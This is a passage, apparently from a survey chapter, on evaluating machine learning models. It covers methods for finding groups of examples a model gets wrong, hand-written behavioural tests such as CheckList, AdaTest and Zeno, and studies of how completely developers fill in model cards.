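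Participants also drew different conclusions from the same photos. All three people agreed on a hypothesis for only 25% of the 40 Domino and PlaneSpot slices, including one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, they gave three different hypotheses. Two hypotheses counted as the same if either of two annotators thought they matched, so disagreement would have been higher under a stricter rule.

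The participants were students looking at everyday objects, and radiologists looking at X-rays might notice more, or at least disagree less. Still, the study is good evidence that a slice only suggests a possible pattern of errors, and that someone has to test the description of that pattern on other examples, including ones the model got right.

Not all later work has taken this up. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) still aims for slices that are "as coherent as possible", to make them easier to interpret. The design of *VISLIX* (2025), an interactive tool for vision models, is closer to what the study recommends. Users can describe a slice in their own words, and the tool calculates how the model performs on it.

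### GH-ESD: propose first, then test

*GH-ESD*, by Zhang, Wang and colleagues at Apple (2025), reverses the usual order by starting with written hypotheses and then looking for examples of each. This suits object detection, where one photo can contain ten cars and the model may miss only the one behind a tree.

Some hypotheses come from a language model that reads a short description of the task and lists likely difficulties, such as "bicycle at night". Others come from captions of the actual data, which a language model searches for recurring features. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, then looks at each object and answers whether the hypothesis fits. The program turns the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" into a number between 0 and 1:

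match = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

Finally, the program checks whether errors become more common as the match gets stronger. It considers only objects with a match above 0.5, sorts them, and fits a line to one stretch of the list at a time. It keeps the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2. In one demonstration, the hypothesis about dumpsters that look like trucks passed. The one about very distant cars failed because the errors showed no consistent trend, and the one about cars hidden by trees had too few examples to judge.

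This test avoids the zebra problem because it includes matching objects that the model got right. Picking the steepest slope from many short stretches makes flukes more likely, but a version that used rank correlation and corrected for multiple tests did about equally well, so the results don't seem to depend on that choice.

To measure performance, Zhang and colleagues had three computer vision researchers study the errors of several models and define 42 kinds of failure. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these kinds. The main measure was precision at 10, the share of the ten most typical members of a discovered slice that belong to the known group. On the object detection half of the benchmark, GH-ESD scored 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2, a program that tags objects and searches combinations of tags.

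The benchmark is easier than real life because Zhang and colleagues replaced the model's prediction with the correct answer wherever an error fell outside the defined groups, so the program never had to deal with unrelated mistakes. The statistical test also contributed less than its place in the design suggests, improving the combined score for precision and recall by an average of 3.7% over a simple cutoff on error rates.

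Most of the performance came from the language model's general knowledge. Hypotheses based on that knowledge alone scored 0.62, while those drawn from the data scored 0.21. Both the language model and the researchers who defined the groups were probably best at thinking of familiar difficulties, so we may learn little from the benchmark about failures that would surprise an expert.

After GH-ESD confirmed that detectors struggled with bicycles partly hidden by a person, the team retrained a detector with extra weight on such images. Its average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, compared with 28.6 after ordinary retraining on bicycle photos. GH-ESD still depends on the vision-language model judging matches correctly and the dataset containing enough examples of each failure. Zhang and colleagues add that any list of generated hypotheses may be incomplete.

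A hypothesis can also be wrong even if it passes a test. *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) looks for misleading cues that image classifiers rely on, and only 50% to 61% of its confirmed hypotheses were correct under strict scoring. The real figure may be higher, because the scoring gave no credit for some reasonable descriptions of backgrounds, such as "forested" and "coastal".

### CB-SLICE: change a concept and watch the prediction

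Domino and GH-ESD both describe failures using a second model, which may have no information about why the first one failed. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts a list of concepts, such as "medium size" or "lake background", and then predicts a label from those concepts alone. Researchers can change one concept by hand and see how the label changes.

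For each error, CB-SLICE sets every concept in turn to absent and to present, and calculates how much the prediction is likely to move:

effect = (1 − c) × D(prediction if absent, original) + c × D(prediction if present, original)

Here c is the probability the model gave the concept, and D measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The program keeps the most influential concepts for each class and clusters the errors by the model's scores for those concepts. It then names each cluster after the concepts that most affect which errors belong to it.

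This can be more informative than a caption, as a result on Waterbirds shows. In this standard benchmark, the background is a misleading clue to whether a bird is a land bird or a water bird. CB-SLICE found a group of land birds that the model had misclassified as water birds, and traced the errors mainly to the concept "medium size". About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the data were water birds. The background couldn't fully explain the errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of land birds on water.

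Konforti and colleagues measured precision at 10 on four benchmarks with known biases. When they trained the two parts of the concept model together, CB-SLICE scored between 0.83 and 1.00, and Domino between 0.41 and 0.86. Newly discovered groups had no known answer to compare with, so the researchers judged them only by looking at examples.

CB-SLICE needs a complete and accurate list of concepts, which brings back much of the labeling that slice discovery was supposed to avoid. In these benchmarks, the list included the features behind the known biases, such as the background in Waterbirds. A failure with a cause outside the list would be much harder to explain. CB-SLICE can show which concepts influence the model's prediction, but it clusters only errors, so someone still has to check whether the model does worse on the full set of inputs that fit the description.

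### Finding error groups in text

Language models also make mistakes that follow a pattern. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it wrongly answered Montreal. It also said that a person moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go south, although Paris is slightly further north. The model may treat cold places as northern ones, but two answers aren't enough to tell.

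*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* proposes showing an annotator one example at a time and having them judge whether it belongs to the same pattern. The program learns from each answer and uses it to choose the next example, often the one whose classification is least certain.

The experiments used online comments from Jigsaw, a dataset for detecting toxic language, and embeddings from the language model Llama 3.1. For a slice labeled "disagree", based on how people react to a comment, the best setup identified which comments belonged to it with 85.8% accuracy, using 250 of a possible 12,504 labels (about 2%).

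The result depends on the setup, which used a neural network that needed careful tuning. With a simpler classifier, a few hundred labels were enough for slices about identity, such as "female" and "christian", but accuracy on "disagree" and "sad" barely improved with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments that express disagreement can be about almost anything, so they tend to share less vocabulary than comments about Christians. Accuracy can also be misleadingly high when a slice is small, because a classifier that always answers "no" is then usually right.

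More importantly, people had already defined all these slices. The experiments measured how little effort it takes to teach a program to recognize a known group. They didn't test whether the program can discover a new group, or whether an annotator would recognize a new pattern after seeing one or two examples.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) clusters a model's wrong answers and pairs those at the edge of each cluster with the most similar questions that the model got right. A language model is given both before it describes the failure, so it has some of the counterexamples that Johnson's participants lacked.

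Once someone has described a pattern, it can be tested statistically in much the same way as a slice of a table. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) compare each proposed pattern with decoys made by shuffling the "yes" and "no" labels for a property among the questions. A real pattern should show a larger difference in error rates than most decoys. It must then show a difference of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions that were not used to choose it.

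The decoy method confirmed a pattern that the researchers had built into a test in which a language model looked up codes in linked tables. The model was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of those that needed a short one. On samples from two public benchmarks, SliceLine found groups with high error rates, but the decoy method confirmed none of the patterns it tested.

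The groups may still be real, because the samples had only 150 and 115 questions. In simulations of that size, the method detected a true difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. Detecting a single real pattern in about 80% of simulations required a difference of roughly 36 points for one benchmark and 46 for the other.

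## What do hand-written behavioral tests add?

A slice finder can only search the examples it has. If no review in the test set contains a sentence like "The food is not poor", the slice finder can't detect that a model misreads it. A person can write the sentence in a few seconds, run the model on it, and repeat the check on every later version of the model.

Ribeiro and colleagues turned this habit into a method called CheckList, which gives testers a grid to fill in. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks require, such as vocabulary, negation, names and the order of events. The columns are three types of test.

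### The three types of test

A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with known answers. To produce many at once, the tester writes a template, such as "I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing)", and lists words for each slot. Two negations ("didn't" and "can't say I"), two verbs ("love" and "like") and three things ("food", "flight" and "service") make 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, all negative. A model that gets 9 of the 12 wrong has a failure rate of 75%. Ribeiro and colleagues ran a test with this template on Google's commercial model for rating the mood of a text, and its failure rate was 76.4%.

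An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the model's rating, such as replacing Cuba with Canada in a tweet to an airline. The model fails on a tweet if the rating changes and the probability behind it shifts by more than 0.1. Google's model failed on 20.8% of the tweets.

A directional expectation test changes the input in a way that should affect the output in a known way. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make its mood more positive. Suppose a model scores a complaint at 0.20, where 1 is fully positive, and the score rises to 0.35 after the tester adds the insult. The model fails because the rise of 0.15 is more than the 0.1 allowed. Google's model failed this test on 34.6% of tweets.

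Only minimum functionality tests need correct answers, so invariance and directional tests work on tweets that nobody has labeled.

### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested three commercial products in November 2019. These are some of the failure rates, in percent:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral sentences, such as "That is a private aircraft" | Minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 |
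| Swap place names | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 |
| Negated criticism, such as "The food is not poor" | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 |
| Late negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 |

A 100% failure rate on a template is less alarming than it looks, because all the sentences share one construction and the rate doesn't measure how often customers write that way.

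But templates can expose a weakness that slicing would miss. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained on movie reviews. On reviews containing a negation, the models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate, respectively, only about a point below their overall accuracy. Yet they failed on 74% and 30% of template sentences such as "I wouldn't say, given it's a Tuesday, that this pilot was great." Real reviews probably contain other clues to the writer's opinion that the templates leave out.

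Another template tested a model that answers questions about a short text. Given texts like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and asked who is a doctor, the model wrongly picked the man 89.1% of the time. When the man was the doctor, it picked the woman only 3.2% of the time.

Ribeiro and colleagues spent five hours with the Microsoft team behind the commercial model to see whether CheckList could help people who already test carefully. The team had its own benchmarks, including one for negation, and had gone through many rounds of bug fixes. It still thought of about 30 new tests, built about 20 of them in the time available, and found many bugs it hadn't known about.

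In a more controlled study, 18 practitioners spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. The six who worked without guidance found an average of 2.2 bugs worth investigating. Another six, who were given CheckList's list of capabilities, found 5.5, and the last six, who were given both the list and the template tools, found 6.2. The groups were small, but most of the gain seems to have come from the list, which is little more than a set of reminders about what to test. The templates mainly increased the number of examples per test, from 5 to 198.

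### False alarms

Software engineers call tests that compare related outputs metamorphic testing, and the idea dates from 1998. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, argues that the method suits products built on language models, because their developers rarely have labeled data and one rule can generate millions of tests.

However, the rule may not hold for every example. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, applied 36 rules to GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 in about 560,000 tests, and the models failed 18% of them on average. The researchers read 937 of the failures and found that about 60% were real. If that sample is typical, the true failure rate was closer to 11%. Some false alarms came from paraphrases or typos that changed the meaning of the text, and others from pairs of answers that differed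 but were both acceptable.

False alarms can be far more common when the output is open-ended. In *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models*, Moshood, Bolante and colleagues (2026) took harmful requests that two recent models had refused, reworded them, and used automated classifiers to flag cases where a model now complied. People who checked the flagged cases judged the great majority to be false alarms.

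Terragni suggests running such tests whenever a model or its instructions change, and tracking the failure rate. This is a sensible use, since a steady share of false alarms has little effect on a comparison over time.

### AdaTest: a language model proposes, a person chooses

Writing tests is slow, even with templates. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, gave most of the writing to a language model, GPT-3. Their tool, AdaTest, works in a loop:

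1. The user starts a topic with a few tests, which the model may well pass.
2. AdaTest shows GPT-3 about seven tests from the topic, and GPT-3 writes dozens more like them.
3. AdaTest runs these on the model under test and sorts them by how badly the model does.
4. The user looks at the top few, keeps the valid ones and groups them into subtopics.
5. The kept tests become examples for the next round.

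Each round moves closer to the model's weak spots. One user began with "This is not good", which the model gave no chance of being positive. After a few rounds, the user reached "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which the model rated positive with a probability of 0.94.

Ten people with a background in machine learning tried both AdaTest and CheckList, with eight minutes for each task. They found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest, some of them on topics that had seemed safe based on CheckList results. In the 2020 tests, Microsoft's model had an error rate of 4% on a test that included clearly positive sentences, but users later found that it called "I really like this place" neutral, even though it got "I really liked this place" right. A low failure rate on a template is therefore weak evidence about how a model handles sentences even slightly outside it.

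In a second study, 24 people with no technical background looked for harmless political statements that a content filter would label toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they typed their own. They always typed their own first, so part of the gain may come from practice, though Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice contributed at most a factor of 2.5.

AdaTest deliberately searches for inputs that cause trouble, but some evidence suggests that the failures it finds are useful for repairs. A software team had already used both CheckList and GPT-3 to improve a model it was building to spot tasks in emails and meeting notes. Two members then found many new bugs in an hour with AdaTest, and one spent about three hours retraining the model on them. The model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged sentences that are really tasks with the share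 of tasks it catches, rose from about 66 to 77 on two new datasets.

The repairs also showed why tests need repeating. After the team taught the model to recognize tasks in passive sentences such as "the experiment will be run next week", the model began to mistake statements of fact, such as "the event will be attended by the dean", for tasks. Another round of testing caught this error.

### Zeno: from a suspicion to a repeatable test

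CheckList and AdaTest help people write tests for language models. Zeno works with any type of data. Cabrera and colleagues began work on it by interviewing 18 practitioners about how they find and track failures.

All 18 worked to improve aggregate metrics but had learned to check their models on real uses too. Eleven made up their own inputs to probe for failures. Ten kept sets of inputs with expected outputs, under names such as "golden test sets", and the other eight wanted to do more detailed testing. Nobody used a standard framework, mainly because the existing ones didn't fit their data or models. Twelve worked in teams that received customer complaints through support staff, often as single examples that were hard to reproduce.

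Keeping track was difficult because the models kept changing, sometimes without warning. One company had to switch from Google's speech-to-text service to Amazon's after an update stopped Google's from picking up filler words like "um", which the company's product needed.

To set up Zeno, a developer writes one short function that runs the model and another that calculates a metric. Optional functions can alter the inputs, for example by adding noise to a recording, or compute a new attribute for each example, such as its loudness. The user does the rest in Zeno's interface, without code. Someone who suspects that a speech model does badly on quiet recordings can filter by loudness, see the error rate, and save the selection as a slice. They can then set an expectation for the slice, such as accuracy above 65%, which Cabrera and colleagues call a behavioral unit test. Zeno checks this test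 on each version of the model, marks failures in red, and warns the user if a slice's results are getting worse across versions.

Computed attributes partly make up for missing labels. In one of the four case studies, a researcher audited a model that looks for breast cancer in small patches of mammograms. The model was about 80% accurate, but the images had almost no recorded attributes. On the advice of imaging specialists, the researcher computed dozens of them, such as gray levels, and found that the model did much worse on dense tissue, which radiologists also find difficult.

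The other participants also used Zeno to test suspicions:

- The developer of a model that classifies phone screenshots confirmed that it did worse on rare types of screen, and noticed new failures within seconds of browsing.
- The developer of a model that detects which way a person is speaking confirmed a sharp drop in accuracy at five meters, and looked for causes such as weaker signals.
- A researcher without a technical background searched two million images from the image generator Stable Diffusion. All the images they saw for prompts containing "scientist" showed men.

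The last finding is a behavior, since no single picture of a male scientist is an error.

Each case study involved one person using Zeno for less than an hour, with no other tool for comparison. The studies show that Zeno can handle very different models, but not that it finds more problems than the notebooks and scripts people already use. Cabrera and colleagues also acknowledge that they barely tested Zeno for tracking models over time, which is the main reason to save a test.

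The team soon turned to generative models. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which Cabrera co-wrote, lets readers browse the models' answers in Zeno. Google's Gemini Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on a large multiple-choice exam, and a breakdown of the results showed that it chose the last option, D, far too often. On a separate set of reasoning problems, it did worse on long questions.

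These datasets had correct answers, but *Generative AI Evaluation Platform* (Cabrera, 2023) lists properties that are harder to check, such as whether a summary sticks to its source or leaks sensitive information. The new version of Zeno added interactive reports and side-by-side comparison of models. It could also automatically find groups with high error rates, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *This is a profile of Zeno, a Mozilla Technology Fund awardee*.

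### Someone has to think of the behavior first

Hand-written tests can miss failures their writers didn't think of. In 2020, all three commercial products passed CheckList's simple fairness tests, correctly rating sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues warned at the time that this didn't make the products fair. When Ribeiro and Lundberg later gave AdaTest a few passing tests on sensitive topics, it quickly found that Microsoft's model rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

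AdaTest only partly solves the problem, because the user still picks the topics. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) examined a model that Ribeiro and Lundberg had debugged with AdaTest until new failures became hard to find. A different tool soon found about five more kinds of bug for each concept they had worked on.

Testers also know some topics better than others. In the study of political statements, participants wrote half of their tests on behalf of the other side. People who held those views were half as likely to say they might post such a statement.

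In *Beyond Testers' Biases*, Yang, Rustogi and colleagues (2023) measured how narrowly people search for things to test. They asked 20 graduate students to test ChatGPT on judging whether a text supports or opposes feminism, or action on climate change. Each student had AdaTest's suggestions for both topics and, for one of them, also had Weaver, a tool that gets related concepts from a language model and displays a varied selection. With Weaver, students listed 57.6% more concepts worth testing, and these covered 47.7% more distinct areas. Without it, they increasingly returned to areas they had already covered.

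Students found about 11 failures per session with or without Weaver. Yang and colleagues expect a wider search to help over longer periods, which is plausible, but their sessions were too short to show it. Weaver also led students away from some ideas. Those who used it rarely explored women in science and engineering, a topic that students without it often thought of.

The ideas for hand-written tests don't all have to come from the tester. Slice finders can suggest groups to check, users can report failures, and language models can list concepts. The researcher who studied Stable Diffusion had seen ordinary people find problems in search results that no researcher had thought of. These sources miss different things, so using several is safer than relying on one. A slice finder can search only data that someone has collected, users report only what they notice, and a language model may overlook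 very specialized or new subjects. A behavioral test can then check whether a suggested failure is real.

A person with a good list of ideas still has to decide what the model should have done. Some of Yang's participants struggled to say whether an output was wrong, although the task had only a few possible answers. AdaTest++, a later version of AdaTest described in *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023), lets testers mark an output "Not sure".

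## What does a model card record, and do developers fill it in?

Slice finders and behavioral tests find weaknesses that later users of a model also need to know about. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed recording such information in a standard document of one or two pages, released with each model. This model card describes what the model is for, how well it works for different groups and where people shouldn't use it. The team included Gebru and Raji, who had worked on the audits of face programs.

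### The nine sections

Mitchell and colleagues suggested nine sections and filled them in for two models. The first was a small model that detects smiles in photos.

| Section | What it should contain | Smile detector |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, license, contact | Google and University of Toronto, 2018, version 1, a neural network |
| Intended use | Expected uses and users, and uses to avoid | Cartoon smiles, finding smiling photos, describing photos to blind people; not for detecting emotion |
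| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect results | Gender and age tested; race, skin type, camera and lighting not tested |
| Metrics | Measures, decision thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
| Evaluation data | Datasets, reasons for choosing them, preparation | Test portion of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos |
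| Training data | The same, where the developer can share it | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by gender, by age and by both |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, steps taken | The faces belong to public figures |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns | No labels for skin type; only two genders |

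In the factors section, developers list what could plausibly affect the model's performance and say which of those factors they tested. For the smile detector, the plausible factors included race, skin type, lens type and humidity, but the developers tested only gender and age because no public smile dataset had labels for the others. Anyone planning to use the detector on darker-skinned faces can therefore see that the developers haven't tested how well it works on them.

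Mitchell and colleagues also recommend testing a model on people other than its expected users. If a model is meant for a workplace where most people look alike, the developer could use one test set that matches the staff and another that includes children, elderly people and others who might walk in.

### Why the results are split by group

Splitting results by one attribute at a time can miss the people who fare worst, as the Face++ figures showed. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with a failed 1976 discrimination lawsuit against General Motors, whose plaintiffs included Emma DeGraffenreid, a Black woman. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women, as secretaries, and many Black people, in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the Black factory workers were men, so separate figures for women and for Black employees would not have shown that a Black woman had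 no chance of a job.

The choice of error rate matters as well. The smile detector's card has four:

- The false positive rate is the share of unsmiling faces that the model calls smiling.
- The false negative rate is the share of smiling faces that it calls unsmiling.
- The false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" answers that are wrong.
- The false omission rate is the share of its "unsmiling" answers that are wrong.

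These can point in different directions. Suppose a model has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 10% in each of two groups, and there are 1,000 photos of each group:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People smiling | 500 | 200 |
| Smiles the model detects | 450 | 180 |
| Unsmiling faces it calls smiling | 50 | 80 |
| False discovery rate | 50/500 = 10% | 80/260 = 31% |

The model is as accurate on smiling faces in group A as in group B, and the same is true of unsmiling faces. But its "smiling" answers are wrong three times as often in group B, because fewer people there smile. The model is therefore fair by one common definition, equal false positive and false negative rates, but not by another, equal false discovery rates. Mitchell and colleagues advise developers to list these three rates and the false omission rate, and to explain which they prioritized.

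"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes an example card for a smile detector. The detector's false discovery rate was much higher for older men than for other groups, and its false negative rate was higher for men as a whole. The paper concludes that the detector might suit an app that looks for fun moments in a photo album, and that further training on photos of older men might even out the errors.

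Small groups also make the results less certain, which is why the card should include confidence intervals. If the true error rate is 10%, a test on 10,000 photos will measure it to within about 0.6 percentage points 95% of the time, while a test on 100 photos will measure it only to within about 6 points.

The second example card covers Perspective API's toxicity classifier, which scores how likely people are to find a comment toxic. Mitchell and colleagues tested it on template sentences with different identity terms, much as CheckList later did. The first version did badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for the first version would have described the fifth inaccurately, so each release needs a new card.

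The format does not prevent developers from filling in a card dishonestly. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that a card's accuracy depends on the people who write it, and they doubt that anyone can soon standardize cards enough to prevent misleading ones. They think outside audits and user feedback are also needed.

Other formats cover what a model card leaves out. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from, what it contains and who is responsible for it. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) describes a method for creating FactSheets in which the writers first ask different groups of people what they need to know at each stage of development, then build the document around the answers. An interactive model card lets readers probe the model themselves instead of only reading the developer's results. Its designers interviewed 10 machine learning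 experts and then tried a prototype on 20 non-expert analysts.

### A card that revealed a gap

A recent card for a predictive model shows how useful the format can be when a developer fills it in. Online platforms recognize known images of child sexual abuse by comparing digital fingerprints. New images have no fingerprint on file, so platforms also use classifiers to estimate whether they show abuse. Only a few of these classifiers are widely used, and their developers had not published model cards.

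OpenAI (2026) published a card for a new classifier of this kind on November 16, 2026. The card follows the 2018 outline fairly closely, with pages on data, intended uses, known limitations and "demographic performance".

The main results were aggregates. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about as many abusive ones. If the number of correct flags stays the same while the total falls to 52%, each flag is about 1.9 times as likely to be correct (1/0.52).

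Three early partners also gave results that sound comparable but measure different things, which a card's metrics section exists to distinguish. Reviewers at one company confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse material, which measures how often such flags are right. Another found that the classifier caught 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which measures how much it misses. At the third, one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for bans.

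The results were much less even across racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports from the card that the main signal detected about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 38.7% of the images tagged as Black, 2.5 to 4 times the rate for the other groups.

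If images tagged as Black made up a tenth of the abuse images in a test set, the gap would lower the overall detection rate by only 2 to 3 points.

Rodriguez and colleagues think OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the figures and should now investigate the cause and show improvement. Mitchell is one of the five writers, so their praise for a model card is to be expected, but their practical argument is sound. An organization that knows the detection rates can decide where to set the threshold for flagging an image and when to have a person review it. No one can say whether rival classifiers do better, because their makers haven't published the same figures. A company that publishes first also risks criticism, and perhaps legal liability, that its competitors avoid by not publishing.

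The size of the gap in everyday use is less certain. Rodriguez and colleagues warn that the result matters for real children only if the test images resemble real cases. They also point out that US racial categories don't measure physical appearance, so the labels may not capture whatever feature causes the classifier's errors.

A card can also tell buyers what kind of classifier they are getting. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* explains that some developers train on real abuse images, which most people can't legally possess, while others combine a nudity detector with a program that estimates age. The combined approach can miss images that don't show the child's face. It might also make more errors for some groups than others, as NIST found in age estimation, but a buyer would need results for each group to know.

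### What developers leave blank

OpenAI's card contains more than most. Most public model cards are on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site displays each model's README, the text file that introduces a project, under the label "Model card", but doesn't check the file's contents.

Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analyzed every model on the site as of October 1, 2022. Of 74,970 models, 32,111 had a card, or 42.8%. Those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most users were downloading something with a card. These are the shares of cards in which each section was filled in:

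| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers wrote most often about how they had built the model and much less often about how well it worked. Liang and colleagues found performance results in only 26.9% of the filled-in evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share may be higher, because they relied on software that looks for keywords and groups similar sentences. The results they found tended to be aggregate metrics, which model cards were supposed to improve on.

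Limitations sections often protected the developer more than they informed the user. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 89.2% of these sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model wasn't intended for production. About half discussed specific limits of the data or the model. Over time, developers filled in the training section more often and the limitations and evaluation sections less often.

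Later evidence suggests that even good cards still lack results by group. Toma and colleagues selected 48 long, detailed cards in English from those of the 1,000 most popular models on the site. Of these, 44 had no results for combinations of groups, and 19 listed no uses to avoid. Forty-five had no decision threshold, but that is less worrying, since several of the models generate text or images and may not have one.

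In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read model cards and scored them against a rubric based on the 2018 proposal. Their sample included 50 Hugging Face cards, all for models with more than 5,000 downloads a month, and cards from GitHub and companies. Most teams that used the term "model card" didn't provide enough information for a user to judge the model. The cards were especially thin on how developers had collected the data, what the test statistics meant and what developers had done about ethical risks. Because the researchers read the cards by hand, these gaps can't just be a side effect of keyword searches.

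### Can prompting or rewards improve the cards?

The gaps may exist because data scientists usually write the documentation after building the model, if at all. They usually build it in a computational notebook, which mixes code with notes. Bhat and colleagues built DocML, an add-on that lets data scientists write the card inside the notebook. It prompts them to complete the sections in the proposal, especially those on ethics, and helps them keep the card up to date as the code changes.

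In a lab study of 16 people, the ones with DocML thought more deliberately about the model's context and ethical concerns, and worked in ways that make a card easier to check and maintain. This is encouraging, but people in a lab know that researchers are interested in their documentation. The study can't show whether they would keep responding to DocML's prompts under a deadline, or whether a prompt would lead anyone to run a test they had skipped.

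A second possibility is that developers would write better cards if it won them more users. Liang and colleagues tested this with an experiment. They picked 42 fairly popular models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee wrote a detailed card for each, which took an average of 40 minutes and 597 words. The researchers then compared weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and subtracted the change over the same period in similar models without new cards:

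effect = (change with a new card) − (change without one)

They added the cards in two batches, a week apart. Downloads of the 26 models in the first batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Downloads of the 16 models in the second batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change.

The combined evidence points to a small effect or none, because the first batch was larger and its estimate much more precise. Liang and colleagues suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the first batch, but this isn't very convincing, since the three weeks after the second batch also included Thanksgiving and a holiday should have affected the comparison models too. Downloads don't show whether people chose a more suitable model or avoided a misuse, which is what the cards are for.

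The experiment shows that lack of time is a weak excuse for having no card at all, since someone who hadn't necessarily built the model could produce one in forty minutes, though running new tests on labeled groups would take far longer.

### Nearly every popular model now has a card

By 2026, having a card had become normal for popular models. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, examined the 500 most downloaded models of one type on Hugging Face, as of January 11, 2026. These were open-weight foundation models, meaning general-purpose models that anyone can download and adapt. They found:

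| Document or information | Share of the 500 models |
|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 99.6% |
| Safety information in the card | 75.2% |
| An explicit license | 85.0% |
| A policy on acceptable use | 21.2% |

The 75.2% is a generous measure of safety documentation because Chae and colleagues searched the cards for keywords from a US government list of AI risks, and a card can contain the word "bias" without reporting any test for it. They found that safety sections often consisted of general warnings, such as "may generate harmful content". A developer who wants to build on the model can't tell from such a warning what was tested, how the model failed or what kind of prompt caused the failure.

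The number of safety keywords in a card depended mainly on who made the model. Cards from Meta and Google contained many, while cards for Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, contained few. Downloads explained less than 1% of the variation. Chae and colleagues conclude that user demand doesn't produce better documentation and that a minimum standard is needed.

Other evidence seems to contradict Chae and colleagues. In Liang's data, the top 100 models had much fuller cards than the rest. In *AdaQE-CG*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 123,013 cards for models with a linked research paper and also found that more popular models had more complete cards. But the studies aren't directly comparable, because Chae and colleagues compared models only within the top 500 and counted words about safety instead of completed fields. Popular models may well have better cards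 than obscure ones, while differences among the most popular may reflect each company's own habits.

Popularity is therefore a poor guide for choosing between two leading models. Cards for text generation models, which made up most of Zhang's sample, also tended to be less complete than cards for other tasks. Some companies document such models in longer system cards instead, but these also have gaps.

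### Letting a language model write the card

Software already writes parts of some model cards. Liang and colleagues found 639 environmental impact sections, of which 542 appeared to come from two automated training tools that had tracked the emissions and inserted the result into a template. This works well because the tools measure the emissions they report.

Several teams have tried to automate the rest with language models. Toma and colleagues built two tools, one of which, MCTidy, rearranges an existing card into the standard sections. In tests on the 48 detailed cards, it left out a median of 4.5% of the individual pieces of information and rarely put one in the wrong place. It also added unsupported content to about 10% of the subsections, mostly vague guesses about matters such as the intended users.

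MCGenie writes a new card from the files in a model's repository, including the research paper if there is one. Of the 48 cards it wrote, 26 had no factual errors, and the other 22 had one to three faulty subsections out of more than 30. About 60% of the errors were details that didn't match the cited source, such as the size of a dataset. Another 23% were plausible guesses, such as one based on a model's name that the model specialized in a certain language. The rest involved citations that the checkers couldn't verify or that supported only one of two conflicting figures.

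Some of the errors began with the developers. For the speech recognition model Whisper large-v3, MCGenie repeated the paper's statement that the model splits sound into 80 frequency bands, but the configuration file gives 128. A careful person might have made the same mistake or noticed that the two sources disagreed.

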